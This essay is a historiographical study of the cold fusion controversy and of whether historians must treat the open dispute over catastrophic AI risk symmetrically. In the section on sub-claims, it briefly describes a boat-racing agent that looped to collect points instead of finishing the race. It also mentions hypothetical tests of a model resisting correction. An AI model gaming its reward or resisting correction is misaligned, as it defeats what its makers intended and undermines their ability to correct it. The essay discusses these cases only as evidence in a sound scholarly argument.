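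*Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) argues that few of these attempts deserve to be called replications. The short paper that Fleischmann and Pons published in April did not explain how to prepare the palladium, load it with deuterium or calibrate the cell, so other chemists had to improvise. Fleischmann and Pons also said that only 10 to 20 per cent of their electrodes produced extra heat, while a well-known attempt at MIT tested just one.

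If 15 per cent of electrodes worked, a laboratory that tested one would find nothing 85 per cent of the time, even if it did everything else correctly. The chance of finding nothing would fall to about 4 per cent after 20 electrodes and about 3 in 10,000 after 50. Many failures together were therefore much stronger evidence against cold fusion than a single failure, unless nearly all the electrodes had the same fault.

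Some of the failures to confirm cold fusion are harder to blame on missing instructions. Britain's Harwell laboratory had Fleischmann's own advice and still found neither heat nor radiation. Another team monitored Pons's own cells in Utah and reported in *Nature* in 1990 that it found no sign of fusion.

On 1 May 1989 the American Physical Society held a session on cold fusion in Baltimore. In *The Tempest In A Test Tube*, Anderson called it a "marathon debunking session" and put the audience at 1,400 scientists. Nathan Lewis, a Caltech chemist, argued that hot spots in the cells could have distorted the temperature readings and that the cells might have stored chemical energy and released it later. He also said Fleischmann and Pons hadn't run enough control experiments, such as identical cells filled with ordinary water. Koonin told the audience, "The experiment is wrong." Eight of the nine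 leading speakers then told reporters they considered the claim dead, and the ninth abstained.

### The Department of Energy panel

The US Secretary of Energy had already asked for an assessment, citing the potential benefits of fusion energy. The panel visited laboratories, held five public meetings and issued its final report on 8 November 1989. It concluded that the heat measurements did "not present convincing evidence" of a useful source of energy, and that fusion of this kind would require "an entirely new nuclear process". It opposed any special funding programme but was "sympathetic toward modest support" for careful experiments within existing programmes.

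The report would have been harsher without Norman Ramsey, the panel's co-chair, who had just won the Nobel Prize in physics. A week before publication, he said he would resign unless his colleagues accepted a preamble he had drafted. The published preamble says that the panel could not state categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved. It notes that supporters could dismiss any failed experiment as "merely not working for unknown reasons", but adds that even one short, valid period of cold fusion "would be revolutionary". John Huizenga, the other co-chair, later wrote that the preamble had weakened the report somewhat.

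Huizenga suspected that Ramsey was deferring to two other Nobel laureates, Julian Schwinger and Willis Lamb, who had proposed ways a metal might make fusion easier. Schwinger said he had never asked whether Fleischmann and Pons were right, only whether some mechanism could release nuclear energy by chemical means. He submitted a paper on this to *Physical Review Letters* in August 1989. The reviewers complained that he hadn't proved his assumptions, and he resigned from the American Physical Society over what he considered their contempt.

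It is hard to say exactly when the question closed. In October 1989 *The New York Times* reported on its front page that recent tests were said to justify more research. By 29 March 1990 *Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, was ready to publish an editorial titled "Farewell (Not Fond) to Cold Fusion". His colleague David Lindley wondered in print whether "a measure of unrestrained mockery" would have ended the affair sooner.

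### Histories with different endings

Four books on the affair appeared between 1991 and 1993. The physicist Frank Close wrote *Too Hot to Handle* (1991), Huizenga wrote *Cold Fusion: The Scientific Fiasco of the Century* (1992) and the journalist Gary Taubes wrote *Bad Science* (1993). All three treated it as a mistake that scientists had exposed. Bond's review of *Bad Science* (1993) gives the book's full title, which includes the words "The Short Life". That phrase works like a narrative sentence, because a life can be called short only after it has ended. Eugene Mallove, who had been chief science writer at MIT's news office, took the opposite view in *Fire from Ice* (1991) and expected Fleischmann and Pons to win.

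Each side accused the other of altering a graph. Close found that the peak presented as evidence of neutrons in the Utah radiation data had moved between versions. Mallove accused fusion researchers at MIT of shifting a heat curve so that it showed no effect. Both accusations could be true, and historians can investigate them without knowing whether cold fusion is real.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch applied the symmetric method to cold fusion in a chapter of *The Golem* (1993). They were interested in what Collins had called the "experimenter's regress". Scientists normally check that an apparatus works by seeing whether it gives the right result, but they can't do this when they disagree about what the right result is. A chemist who measures no extra heat has either shown that there is none or failed to build a proper cell. Ramsey's preamble describes almost the same problem.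 In Collins and Pinch's account, the dispute ended when the scientific community made a decision, based partly on whose skill people trusted.

*Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* (Goodstein, 1994), which Messinger and colleagues quote at length, begins with a conference that drew 250 scientists to Hawaii in December 1993. Goodstein, a physicist and vice provost of Caltech, was a friend of the critics there, but also of Francesco Scaramuzzi, who ran cold fusion experiments in Italy. He thought that the Baltimore meeting had ended the matter for mainstream science and that Lewis's criticisms were correct. But he also saw that closure had done some damage. He wrote that "crackpots flourish" because outsiders no longer read cold fusion papers and supporters felt too besieged to criticise one another.

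Goodstein heard Scaramuzzi tell physicists in Rome that extra heat almost always appeared once the palladium held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms for each atom of metal. If so, too little deuterium could explain all the early failures. The audience listened politely but, in Goodstein's opinion, didn't take it in. Goodstein did not say that Scaramuzzi was right. In 2010 he wrote that if fusion had really occurred, conventional science would eventually have to notice, and that if it hadn't, the episode would remain a footnote. He won't have to withdraw that sentence, whichever turns out to be true. The editors at Caltech were less careful when they wrote, in a caption for a reprint of his 1994 essay, that three Caltech scientists "burst the cold fusion bubble".

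In *Undead Science* (2002), the sociologist Bart Simon started from the fact that research had continued after almost everyone considered the question closed. He drew on interviews and time spent in a laboratory. According to a short review by Britz, the book's main point is that cold fusion died for mainstream science but lives on in a parallel community, which includes researchers who divert money from other grants, retired scientists working at home, and amateurs. Britz found Simon weak on physics and chemistry but valued his timeline and interviews. In another review, Mosher added his own verdict by calling the Utah results "irreproducible (hence erroneous)". The "hence" doesn't follow, since a real effect can be hard to reproduce.

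Some supporters were as sure of the outcome as Huizenga was. In a 1994 letter to Physics Today, one looked forward to watching American physicists scramble for money after the "complete triumph" of cold fusion. *Demarcating Science*, a 2009 dissertation, examines why scientists rejected cold fusion but treats it as settled that later evidence "has proved" it real. The dissertation is Whig history written for the losing side, and its explanation of the rejection depends on a vindication that hasn't happened.

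| History | Position | What the writer took the ending to be |
|---|---|---|
| Close, 1991; Huizenga, 1992; Taubes, 1993 | Against | Scientists had exposed an error |
| Mallove, 1991 | For | Still to come, with a win for cold fusion |
| Collins and Pinch, 1993 | Symmetric | A decision by the scientific community |
| Goodstein, 1994 | Doubtful, with friends on both sides | Closed for the mainstream, with a small chance of reopening |
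| Simon, 2002 | Aims to be neutral | Closed for the mainstream, while research went on elsewhere |
| *Demarcating Science*, 2009 | For | Cold fusion had turned out to be real |
| Messinger and colleagues, 2026 | For, as participants | Unfinished, and going their way |

Simon's account has held up best because its only claims are that most scientists had stopped asking the question and that some hadn't. Both were true in 2002 and still are.

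### Later reviews and money

In 2004, at the request of cold fusion researchers, the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to look at the evidence again. Six were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions had occurred at low energies, including one who was completely convinced. The other twelve were unconvinced, even though the researchers had written the survey of evidence that the reviewers read. The reviewers agreed almost unanimously that agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals, which suggests that some saw something worth pursuing. But the department wrote in its summary that the reviewers' conclusions were similar to those of 1989.

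Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion in 2015. It spent about $10 million on some 12 projects involving about 30 researchers, who kept the work confidential until they published in *Nature* in 2019. They found no evidence of cold fusion. They also said they hadn't managed to create the conditions that supporters consider necessary, so the 1989 dismissal had perhaps been premature. They still thought "continued scepticism" was justified.

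Messinger and colleagues object that the Google teams called their experiments replications although no full description of the original existed. If they are right, the Google result is weaker evidence against Fleischmann and Pons. But the lack of a full description also makes the 1989 claim almost impossible to confirm, since nobody can show that a successful cell works the way the original did. Messinger and colleagues mention only one exact replication, by a French team led by Lonchampt in 1996, which reported extra heat.

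ARPA-E, the part of the US Department of Energy that funds risky research, held a workshop in October 2021 on low-energy nuclear reactions, the name many supporters now prefer for cold fusion. In its announcement, the agency admitted that after more than thirty years there was still no "widely accepted, on-demand, repeatable" experiment. It told applicants for funding to concentrate on detecting radiation, because small errors can easily look like extra heat, and gave about $10 million to eight projects. The European Union also funded two projects, with about €4 million and €5.7 million. These grants show that the subject has become more respectable, but they are not evidence that the effect exists.

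### The 2025 paper in *Nature*

In August 2025 *Nature* published an experiment by Kuo-Yi Chen, Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues at the University of British Columbia. Berlinguette had led the Google-funded paper. The new experiment used palladium, deuterium and electrochemistry, as Fleischmann and Pons had, so readers could easily take it for a vindication.

The apparatus fires fast deuterium ions into one side of a piece of palladium foil. Some of them hit deuterium already in the metal and fuse, a reaction physicists have known about since 1934. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) explains that the researchers waited until the fusion rate levelled off, then switched on an electrochemical cell that pushed more deuterium into the foil from the other side. The number of fusions they detected rose by about 15 per cent, because the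 incoming ions had more deuterium to hit. According to the University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025), one volt packed in as much deuterium as a pressure of 800 atmospheres would have.

| | Claimed in 1989 | Reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the fusion | Loading the palladium with deuterium | Fast ions fired into the palladium |
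| What the electrochemistry does | Causes the fusion | Raises the rate by about 15 per cent |
| Main evidence | Heat | Neutrons |
| Energy | More comes out than goes in | Less than a ten-billionth of what goes in comes out |

The paper therefore shows that electrochemistry can raise the rate of an already accepted kind of fusion, but not that deuterium fuses in palladium without the ions. It also provides no evidence of extra heat, which the researchers did not measure. At the reported efficiency, a machine using a kilowatt would produce less than a ten-millionth of a watt from fusion. Fleischmann and Pons had claimed more than ten watts from each cubic centimetre of palladium. In a separate statement, Berlinguette's research group at the University of British Columbia (2025) said that the increase in the fusion rate "does not imply a path to energy production".

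A historian can still connect the two experiments. The announcement in 1989 led to Google's programme, which led to the Canadian experiment. That narrative sentence is already true and will stay true even if Fleischmann and Pons's results came entirely from their own mistakes.

Other recent work also starts with fast particles. In August 2026 Berkeley Lab (2026) offered companies a licence for a method that uses particles from radioactive material to trigger fusion in metal containing deuterium. The method produces the protons and neutrons that physicists expect from ordinary fusion. It may be useful as a radiation source that can be switched on and off, but it isn't what Fleischmann and Pons claimed either.

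### The sceptics' case today

The best case against cold fusion now rests on the 37 years of work since the spring of 1989, rather than on what happened then. A sceptic can make it while admitting that some of the early tests were hasty and that *Nature* behaved badly. Real effects usually become clearer as instruments improve, but reports of extra heat, though they have come from many laboratories, remain irregular. ARPA-E could not find one experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat on demand.

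Cold fusion hasn't become any easier to explain. Huizenga said that it needed three miracles. The nuclei had to fuse despite their repulsion, they had to do so without producing the usual neutrons, and any energetic radiation they emitted instead had to disappear before it left the cell. A supporter who explains one of these still has to explain the other two.

Supporters reply that the hundreds of papers reporting something odd can't all be wrong, but errors can produce hundreds of papers. If researchers ran 4,000 cells and a fault made 5 per cent of them appear to give extra heat, there would be 200 positive results and no fusion. The papers would support one another much more strongly if they gave consistent figures for how much heat to expect from a given cell.

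In *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), the biologist Jerry Coyne allows that the failed replications might have missed a real effect, but he thinks there have been enough of them, together with the theoretical objections, to rule out taking cold fusion seriously. Scientific American's *Genie in a Bottle* calls the subject "prime ground for wishful thinking", because everybody would like cheap and limitless energy. The risk of wishful thinking is a reason for care, but it is not evidence against the effect.

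Sceptics can't identify the error behind every positive report, and they don't need to claim that cold fusion is impossible. Their case justifies a low probability for the heat claim. It doesn't settle how low the probability has to be before people should stop investigating, which is the question that most interests supporters.

### A history by participants

*Gatekeeping* is subtitled *A Partial History of Cold Fusion*, and its authors mean "partial" as both incomplete and partisan. Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler belong to an MIT team in the ARPA-E programme. Both received support from the Anthropocene Institute, which the paper names as a funder. The institute's president, Carl Page, has invested in Brillouin Energy, a cold fusion company, according to an earlier paper by Huw Price, the third author. The authors declare no relevant financial interests and say plainly that they hope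 to contribute to the field.

Their main charge is that scientists broke the prudential standard, under which a possibility with very high stakes deserves attention even when it is improbable. The harm here would have been missing a source of clean energy. They insist that the charge does not depend on hindsight, because behaviour can be reckless even if nobody gets hurt.

This is true of several of their criticisms. Anyone could see in 1989 that the published instructions were incomplete and that MIT had tested one electrode, and in 1990 that Lindley was recommending mockery. Messinger and colleagues take their version of the standard from work that the philosopher Heather Douglas published after 2000, but Richard Rudner had argued in 1953 that scientists must consider how serious a mistake would be before they accept a hypothesis. Scientists in 1989 could have known this argument, though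 probably few did.

Other parts of the paper do rely on later events. It says that scientists kept the subject closed for decades "despite later experimental successes", but many physicists don't accept that there were any. It calls the years from 1995 to 2014 "The Middle Ages" and the following decade "The Renaissance". Those names assume that learning revived, though a sceptic could describe the change as a return of funding.

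The comparison with reckless behaviour also depends on how likely the harm was. Driving fast is much more reckless past a school, where a child might well step out, than across an empty desert. To show that dismissing cold fusion was reckless, Messinger and colleagues need to estimate how likely it was to be real on the evidence of 1989, and they don't. By that November, a physicist who knew about the missing neutrons and the failure at Harwell could reasonably have put the probability well below 1 per cent.

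Another case from their paper shows why the estimate matters. In June 1988 *Nature* published results by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste that would have supported homeopathy if they had held up. Messinger and colleagues mention the criticism *Nature* received as one reason Maddox was so hard on cold fusion nine months later. They don't ask whether it was also reckless to dismiss Benveniste, although a new kind of medicine would have been enormously valuable. If dismissing him wasn't reckless, the reason must be that his claim was too improbable, and most physicists thought the same of cold fusion.

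The paper ends with three verdicts, each with its own level of confidence:

1. With "near-certainty", scientists grossly violated the prudential standard.
2. With "high probability", they dismissed some interesting new science.
3. With "significant probability", which is "difficult to assess accurately", they dismissed the source of an important technology.

It makes sense to judge the verdicts separately, because one can be wrong even if the others are right. The verdict about prudence concerns conduct, so the evidence for it already exists. But "near-certainty" is too strong, at least for the Department of Energy panel. Messinger and colleagues say the panel overlooked what could be lost by wrongly dismissing cold fusion, because its report never explicitly mentions this. Yet Ramsey's preamble said that a single genuine case would be revolutionary, and the panel recommended modest support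 for further experiments. That is roughly what a prudent panel would have done with an improbable claim. The charge fits *Nature* much better, because its ridicule made the question harder to reopen.

The verdict about new science depends on ruling out ordinary explanations such as measurement error. Messinger and colleagues say such an explanation is unlikely but that they "won't argue the point here", so readers can't check the grade. Elsewhere they make the more cautious claim that there were anomalies worth investigating twenty years ago. The 2004 review supports that claim, but anomalies worth investigating can still turn out to be measurement errors.

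The verdict about technology includes no number or date. "Significant" could mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent, so a historian writing in 2050 could not say whether Messinger and colleagues had been too confident.

### Price's bets

Price, a philosopher of science, became interested in cold fusion around the time he was helping to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling the astronomer Martin Rees in 2012 that some of the risks they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. They founded the centre with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype, and hoped Cambridge's reputation would make neglected risks more respectable.

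For Price, cold fusion was a real case of what he calls wrongful dismissal. In 2017 the centre held a workshop where researchers with unpopular views spoke about AI risk, nanotechnology, geoengineering and cold fusion. Price argued that such subjects can fall into a "reputation trap". Scientists avoid a discredited subject because they fear for their reputations, so nobody they respect reports new evidence, and the subject stays discredited. If the subject is a catastrophic risk, they might find out too late that the warning was right.

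Robert Duncan's experience is some evidence for the trap. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* sent Duncan, a physicist who had assumed that cold fusion was debunked, to examine an Israeli laboratory. He came back convinced that the extra heat was real. An angry professor then telephoned him and refused to go through the data. But the Google teams, protected by money and a famous name, also investigated and found no effect. The trap can't explain their result, although it can explain why few scientists looked.

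The comparison with AI risk also has limits. Price says that little is lost if research on cold fusion leads nowhere. The same is true of research on AI risk, but not of a decision to stop building the most capable systems. And fear of AI is hardly a taboo subject in 2026, since Nobel laureates and employees of the leading companies discuss it in newspapers.

Price's 2022 paper reprints three of his earlier pieces, from 2015, 2017 and 2019, with light edits. He says he chose not to update the first with hindsight, which makes the reprint unusually useful to a historian. In 2015 he was hopeful about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. By 2019 he conceded that Rossi had not produced convincing evidence and that there were signs of dishonesty. He now thought it "greatly more likely than not" that another company, Brillouin Energy, had a device that gave off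 substantial extra heat.

Price had also bet several critics, at long odds, that either Rossi or Brillouin would produce evidence within three years that made a working device more likely than not. The two sides disagreed about the result, so three physicists decided it in mid-2019, and they ruled against Price on both Rossi and Brillouin. They were more open to his weaker claim that the field deserved serious attention. Their decision was about the evidence, so it doesn't prove that Brillouin had no working device, but it suggests that Price overestimated how convincing such evidence should be.

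Price went further with Clean Planet, a Japanese company that had published a chart of its progress. He put the chance that its claims were true at 80 per cent or more. He considered only two alternatives, gross error and deception, and thought both unlikely. Similar reasoning had made him hopeful about Rossi. He also repeated a Japanese press report that Clean Planet and a boiler manufacturer would have a prototype in 2022 and a commercial product in 2023. In January 2026 Messinger and colleagues still thought the company was doing very well, but acknowledged that no group had yet released a working reactor. The forecast for 2023 has failed, but the 80 per cent estimate had no deadline and remains unresolved.

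## Whether an open question forces a symmetric method

In their study of cold fusion, Collins and Pinch explained believers and sceptics in the same way. A historian of AI risk may seem to have no choice but to do likewise, because nobody knows who is right. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A historian may explain a belief by its truth only if she knows that it is true.
2. Nobody knows the truth about catastrophic AI risk.
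3. So she can't use truth to explain what anyone believes about that risk.
4. If she can't use truth, she must explain both sides by the same kinds of causes.

A historian explains a belief by its truth when she writes, for example, "Barry Marshall thought that bacteria caused ulcers because they do." A historian in 1983 could not have written that, but she could have written that Marshall and Robin Warren kept finding the same curved bacteria in samples from patients' stomachs, and that most doctors had been taught that nothing could live in so much acid. The first three steps mostly hold up, but the fourth doesn't follow from them.

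### Whether truth ever explains a belief

David Bloor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, would object that the first step allows too much. In the 1970s he and Barry Barnes founded the Strong Programme, which studies what causes people to hold scientific beliefs. Bloor wrote in 1976 that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs", a passage reproduced in the course slides *Strong Programme*. His rule makes no exception for questions scientists have settled. So it wouldn't matter to Bloor that the question about AI is open, since a historian who knew the answer still couldn't use it to explain why people believed what they did.

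One of his reasons concerns a dispute that began around 1910. The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny oil drops and concluded that charge comes in equal units, each the charge of one electron. Felix Ehrenhaft, in Vienna, did similar experiments and reported smaller charges, which he attributed to "sub-electrons". Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, quotes Bloor's comment that electrons acted on both men's instruments. Something common to both experiments can't explain why the men disagreed, so the electron "drops out of the story".

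The philosopher Tim Lewens answered with a story about Jim, who meets Bigfoot in a cave, and John, who doesn't. Bigfoot is a large part of the reason Jim believes in Bigfoot. Jeff Kochan replied that we always explain why one thing happened rather than another, so the explanation depends on the contrast. Bouterse accepts this but thinks it counts against Bloor. "Because there are electrons" doesn't explain why Millikan rather than Ehrenhaft believed in electrons, but it may be a good explanation of why Millikan believed in electrons rather than sub-electrons. Bouterse seems right. Bloor's argument works for comparisons between people who faced the same evidence, but it doesn't justify a general ban.

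Predictions are a special case because the predicted event comes after the belief, whereas Bigfoot has to be in the cave before Jim can meet him. A catastrophe in 2040 can't have caused anybody's fear in 2026, but the two could share a cause. A forecaster expects rain because the pressure is falling, and the same weather system later brings the rain. Likewise, if AI does cause a catastrophe, a later historian might find that something about the systems of 2026 both worried researchers and led to the disaster. She would then explain the worry by what the researchers had noticed about the systems, not by the disaster. The third step therefore holds for the catastrophe itself even after the question is resolved.

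### Latour and Collins on open disputes

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who studied scientists at work, distinguished open disputes from settled ones. In *Science in Action* (1987), he observed that scientists talk about nature differently during a dispute and after it. While they disagree, none of them can win by claiming that nature is on her side, because they are disagreeing about what nature is like. Once they agree, they say that nature settled the matter. Latour compared nature to a constitutional monarch, who does nothing during an election and afterwards reads out the winner's programme.

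Under his third rule of method, the analyst should be as undecided as the scientists about an open question and should accept their answer to a closed one, because disputing what no scientist disputes takes too much effort. But even then she can't use the answer to explain how the dispute ended. Physicists now agree that René Blondlot's N-rays don't exist, but a historian still has to find out what persuaded physicists in 1904, who couldn't consult today's physics.

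Latour's rule applies once scientists have stopped disputing a question, even if their answer is wrong. A historian following it in 1970 would have accepted that stress and acid caused ulcers. The rule can therefore help historians decide when to stop arguing with scientists, but it does not ensure that the scientists are right.

Harry Collins, the British sociologist who wrote about cold fusion with Trevor Pinch, recommends methodological relativism, in which the analyst proceeds as though the natural world had no effect on what people come to believe about it. He offers this as a working rule and takes no position on whether beliefs really form that way. Pinch recalls that Barnes and Bloor thought it important to add that they believed in an external world, whereas Collins thought such statements made no difference to the research.

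Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, gives two practical reasons for the rule. An analyst who decides which side is right may only be repeating what she grew up believing. She may also stop looking for the causes of that side's belief, as if it explained itself, and blame the other side for failing to see the obvious.

Collins allows that someone could reasonably drop the rule after a long consensus. He suggested that in 30 or 40 years a person who doubted gravitational waves might seem as odd as one who doubted that radio telescopes detect stars. He didn't expect to learn much from a history written on that basis. He objects mainly to philosophers who write "premature Whig history" about questions that scientists are still working on.

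| | While the dispute is open | After it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Bloor | Explain both sides by the same types of cause | Do the same |
| Latour | Be as undecided as the scientists | Accept the answer, but don't use it to explain how the dispute ended |
| Collins | Proceed as if nature had no effect on belief | Usually do the same; after decades of agreement one could stop, with little benefit |

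Both of Collins's reasons matter more when a question is open, because there is no established answer to show a historian that she has picked the wrong side. They are good reasons to be careful when writing about AI risk. But a historian can also guard against the influence of her upbringing by stating her view and asking an opponent to read her drafts, so Collins's reasons support a symmetric method but don't make it compulsory.

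### Sub-claims that may already have an answer

The second step treats catastrophic AI risk as one question, but the belief has several parts. I. J. Good's forecast about timing has already failed, so a historian may explain why he got the date wrong.

The weakest version of the sub-claim about goals may also have an answer. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. In a publicly available recording, its boat catches fire, crashes into other boats and never finishes the race. The program still scored about 20 per cent more than human players. A historian can explain some researchers' belief that AI might do things its makers didn't want by saying that they had seen it happen.

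It is less clear whether this counts as an unintended goal. The makers wanted a boat that won races, but they rewarded the program for points, and it collected points. Bouterse illustrates a similar difficulty with whales. Suppose people hold that animals that suckle their young are mammals, that mammals live on land and that everything in the sea is a fish. When they find that whales suckle their young, they have to give up one of these rules, but the discovery doesn't determine which. Similarly, the recording of the boat shows what happened but doesn't settle whether to call the program a machine with its own goal or a badly written instruction.

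A settled part of the question also explains less than it may seem to. Many people who fear extinction agree with many who don't that programs like this one misbehave. Bloor's argument about Millikan and Ehrenhaft does hold here, because what both sides have seen can't explain why only one of them came to expect a catastrophe.

People who are certain about AI might reject the second step. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly inevitable may say that the answer is already known and that calling the question open favours the sceptics, while someone who thinks the fear is absurd may say that it favours those who fear extinction. But the historian only has to claim that nobody has yet produced evidence that settles the question for informed people who start from different views, and the surveys of researchers support that.

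### From truth to causes

People can find bad reasoning while a question is still open, so the assumption behind the fourth step, that a historian must know the truth to tell good reasoning from bad, is false. In April 1989, while chemists were still trying to repeat the Utah experiment, Georgia Tech withdrew its report of neutrons because its detector had been responding to heat. Nobody had to know whether cold fusion was real to see that those readings were no evidence for it.

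The philosopher Karyn Freedman makes a more general objection to Bloor and Barnes in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain* (2005). She agrees with them that every standard of good reasoning comes from society, as table manners do, but denies that the symmetric method follows. People in a society that expects beliefs to rest on evidence sometimes check their beliefs and drop the ones that fail. A belief someone has kept after such a check has a different kind of cause from one she took up blindly or because of a grudge. Freedman adds that Bloor and Barnes never list the kinds of causes, so it is unclear what "the same kinds" would rule out.

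If evidence and argument count as causes of belief, a historian can follow the symmetric method strictly and still conclude that one side argued better. She can examine what evidence each side had and how they used it, and she may find that one side was careless. If she counts only social causes, such as training, money and friendship, the method does prevent her from comparing arguments. But an open question gives her no reason to exclude the other causes, and Bloor himself didn't limit the causes of belief to social ones.

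Another of Bloor's arguments for looking at society is that evidence never forces scientists to accept a single theory. They can always save a favourite idea by changing something else. Bouterse replies that evidence can make a difference without being decisive. To prove that it plays no part, Bloor would have to show that scientists would have believed the same things whatever they had observed, and Bouterse knows of nobody who defends that.

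Both sides of the debate over AI risk can include good and bad reasoning. One researcher may fear AI because she ran tests in which a model resisted correction, and another because his friends fear it. One sceptic may have found a fault in those tests, and another may doubt the danger because he works for a company that sells the model. A historian can distinguish the people who relied on evidence from those who didn't by examining how each reached their view, without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

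### Abstention, symmetric method and equal credence

People who say that a historian should be neutral may be asking for abstention, the symmetric method, or equal credence. Abstention means not using the truth or falsity of a belief to explain why people held it. The symmetric method means explaining both sides' beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Equal credence means considering both sides equally likely to be right.

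A historian can adopt equal credence, abstention or symmetry without the other two. If she privately puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent but keeps that figure out of her explanations, she practises abstention without equal credence. If she thinks the chances are even but explains alarmed people's views by their evidence and sceptics' views by their salaries, she has equal credence and abstention but not symmetry. Bloor held to symmetry without equal credence, since he believed in electrons and still wanted to explain Millikan's and Ehrenhaft's views in the same way.

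Collins illustrates the difference with the Catholic Mass. Many people in the south of Ireland believe that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, and many in the north believe that they only represent them. He explains both beliefs by upbringing, and he explains his own disbelief the same way, since he grew up as a scientifically minded, atheistic Jew. These explanations don't show whether the bread changes. People can learn something true from their parents, so explaining a belief by upbringing doesn't discredit it.

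Barnes and Bloor wrote, in a sentence quoted by the philosophy website Future Based, that beliefs are all "on a par" as far as the causes of their credibility are concerned. This is a claim about why people find beliefs credible, not about how credible the beliefs are, though readers could easily mistake it for a demand for equal credence. An article in Physics World similarly separates two meanings of "relativism". Philosophical relativists say that truth depends on who is judging, while methodological relativists only promise to study impartially how knowledge develops.

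Equal credence wouldn't be neutral about AI, because the resulting probability depends on how the historian divides opinion into sides. If the two sides are "AI will cause human extinction" and "it won't", equal credence means a 50 per cent chance of extinction. That is far higher than the median answer in either of the last two AI Impacts surveys, and would put her among the more alarmed researchers. If she instead divides opinion into three camps, those who say 1, 10 and 95 per cent, and trusts each equally, she gets about 35 per cent.

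A historian who doesn't know whether AI will cause a catastrophe can't explain people's beliefs by the answer. The open question rules out only that kind of explanation. She can still judge their reasoning and make her own estimate of the risk.

Abstention also applies only to explaining beliefs. Collins says policy should not be symmetrical, because governments have to act long before anyone knows who was right. He would have them rely on the best judgment available. A legislator voting on an AI bill can't abstain in the historian's sense, since even a decision to wait depends on some view of how large the danger is.

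### A signatory and an opponent in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, published on 30 May 2023. Yann LeCun did not, and objected in public the same day. They are useful to compare because they had so much in common. LeCun had worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in the late 1980s, and in 2019 they received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the statement.

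Hinton had left Google that month, saying he wanted to speak freely. He said chatbots had recently changed his mind about how soon machines might become cleverer than people. He also stressed that many copies of one program can each learn something different and share it almost at once, which people can't do. LeCun, then at Meta, replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of threats to humanity, largely because it didn't exist. He thought it was too early to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe until somebody had a basic design for an AI as clever as a dog.

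A historian who takes no position on whether AI is dangerous can't write that Hinton saw the danger or that LeCun saw through the hype. She can ask whether employers, friends and training influenced people on both sides. Meta's business might have made LeCun more relaxed about the risk, and leaving Google might have made Hinton freer to voice his worries, but she needs evidence for either claim. Their disagreement can't be explained by the training they shared or by the chatbots they had both seen.

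She can also compare their arguments. Hinton's point about copies is a reason to expect very capable machines, but it doesn't show that they would have harmful goals. LeCun's point about dogs implies that the danger wasn't close, but it doesn't show that a superhuman machine would be safe. So neither argument, as given here, bears directly on whether people could correct such a machine. Anyone could have noticed these gaps in May 2023, and they will remain when the outcome is known.

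Each man said much more elsewhere, so a fair comparison would need to cover more than one month. She might come to think that one of them had the better case, which would break neither abstention nor the symmetric method as long as she had asked the same questions of both.

### Analysts who become part of the dispute

Three researchers at the University of Wollongong in Australia doubted that neutrality was possible in practice. Scott, Richards and Martin (1990), in *Captives of Controversy*, each describe studying a live dispute. (Evelleen Richards, who also wrote with Brian Martin on closure, is not the Richards who co-wrote the essay on AI and extinction.)

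Pam Scott studied a new animal health laboratory that wanted to import live foot-and-mouth virus. Farmers feared that an escape would close their export markets. Scott had no stake in the matter and meant to be dispassionate. The agency in charge of the laboratory let her see its files on the condition that she clear her writing with it, and then constantly challenged her conclusions. One supporter of the laboratory called one of her papers a "mischievous beat-up". Opponents circulated her papers and invited her to address farmers' groups.

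Martin studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water. He interviewed 11 leading supporters and 6 leading opponents in Australia, then sent all of them a draft. Five of the opponents sent comments. Only two supporters answered, and both wanted nothing to do with the article. When he later wrote a book, all three opponents he approached commented on the manuscript, but only 4 of 12 supporters did.

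Richards studied the dispute over vitamin C and cancer. Linus Pauling and Ewan Cameron gave her access to their files, and Cameron told her that he might have written her paper himself. Charles Moertel, who had worked on the negative trials at the Mayo Clinic, praised the part of her paper that looked for social causes behind the case for vitamin C, but condemned the part that treated ordinary cancer medicine in the same way. She eventually sent a US government office a criticism of its draft report on the treatment, and concluded that she too had been "captured".

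Scott and colleagues conclude that a symmetric study of a live dispute is "almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility". If most experts call a view nonsense, taking it as seriously as its rival improves its standing. Other methods also involve the analyst in the dispute, because a study that assumes the experts are right helps the experts. For example, the American Cancer Society used a fairly cautious sociological account of Laetrile in its campaign against unproven treatments.

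In his 1991 reply, *Captives and Victims*, Collins accepts almost all of this but not the conclusion that trying to be neutral is pointless. He separates how researchers do their work from what other people do with it. Sociologists who measure poverty carefully may embarrass a government, but that doesn't make their measurements biased. Nobody can control how others use a study, and Collins worried that charlatans might use his work on parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers. He still thought he could defend that work against a charge of bias by pointing to what he had done.

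Martin, Richards and Scott (1991) raise three difficulties in reply in *Who's a Captive?*. The method affects what people will tell the researcher, as Martin found when studying the fluoride debate. A researcher who knows that symmetry usually helps one side takes a position by choosing it. Funding and careers influence which methods researchers use.

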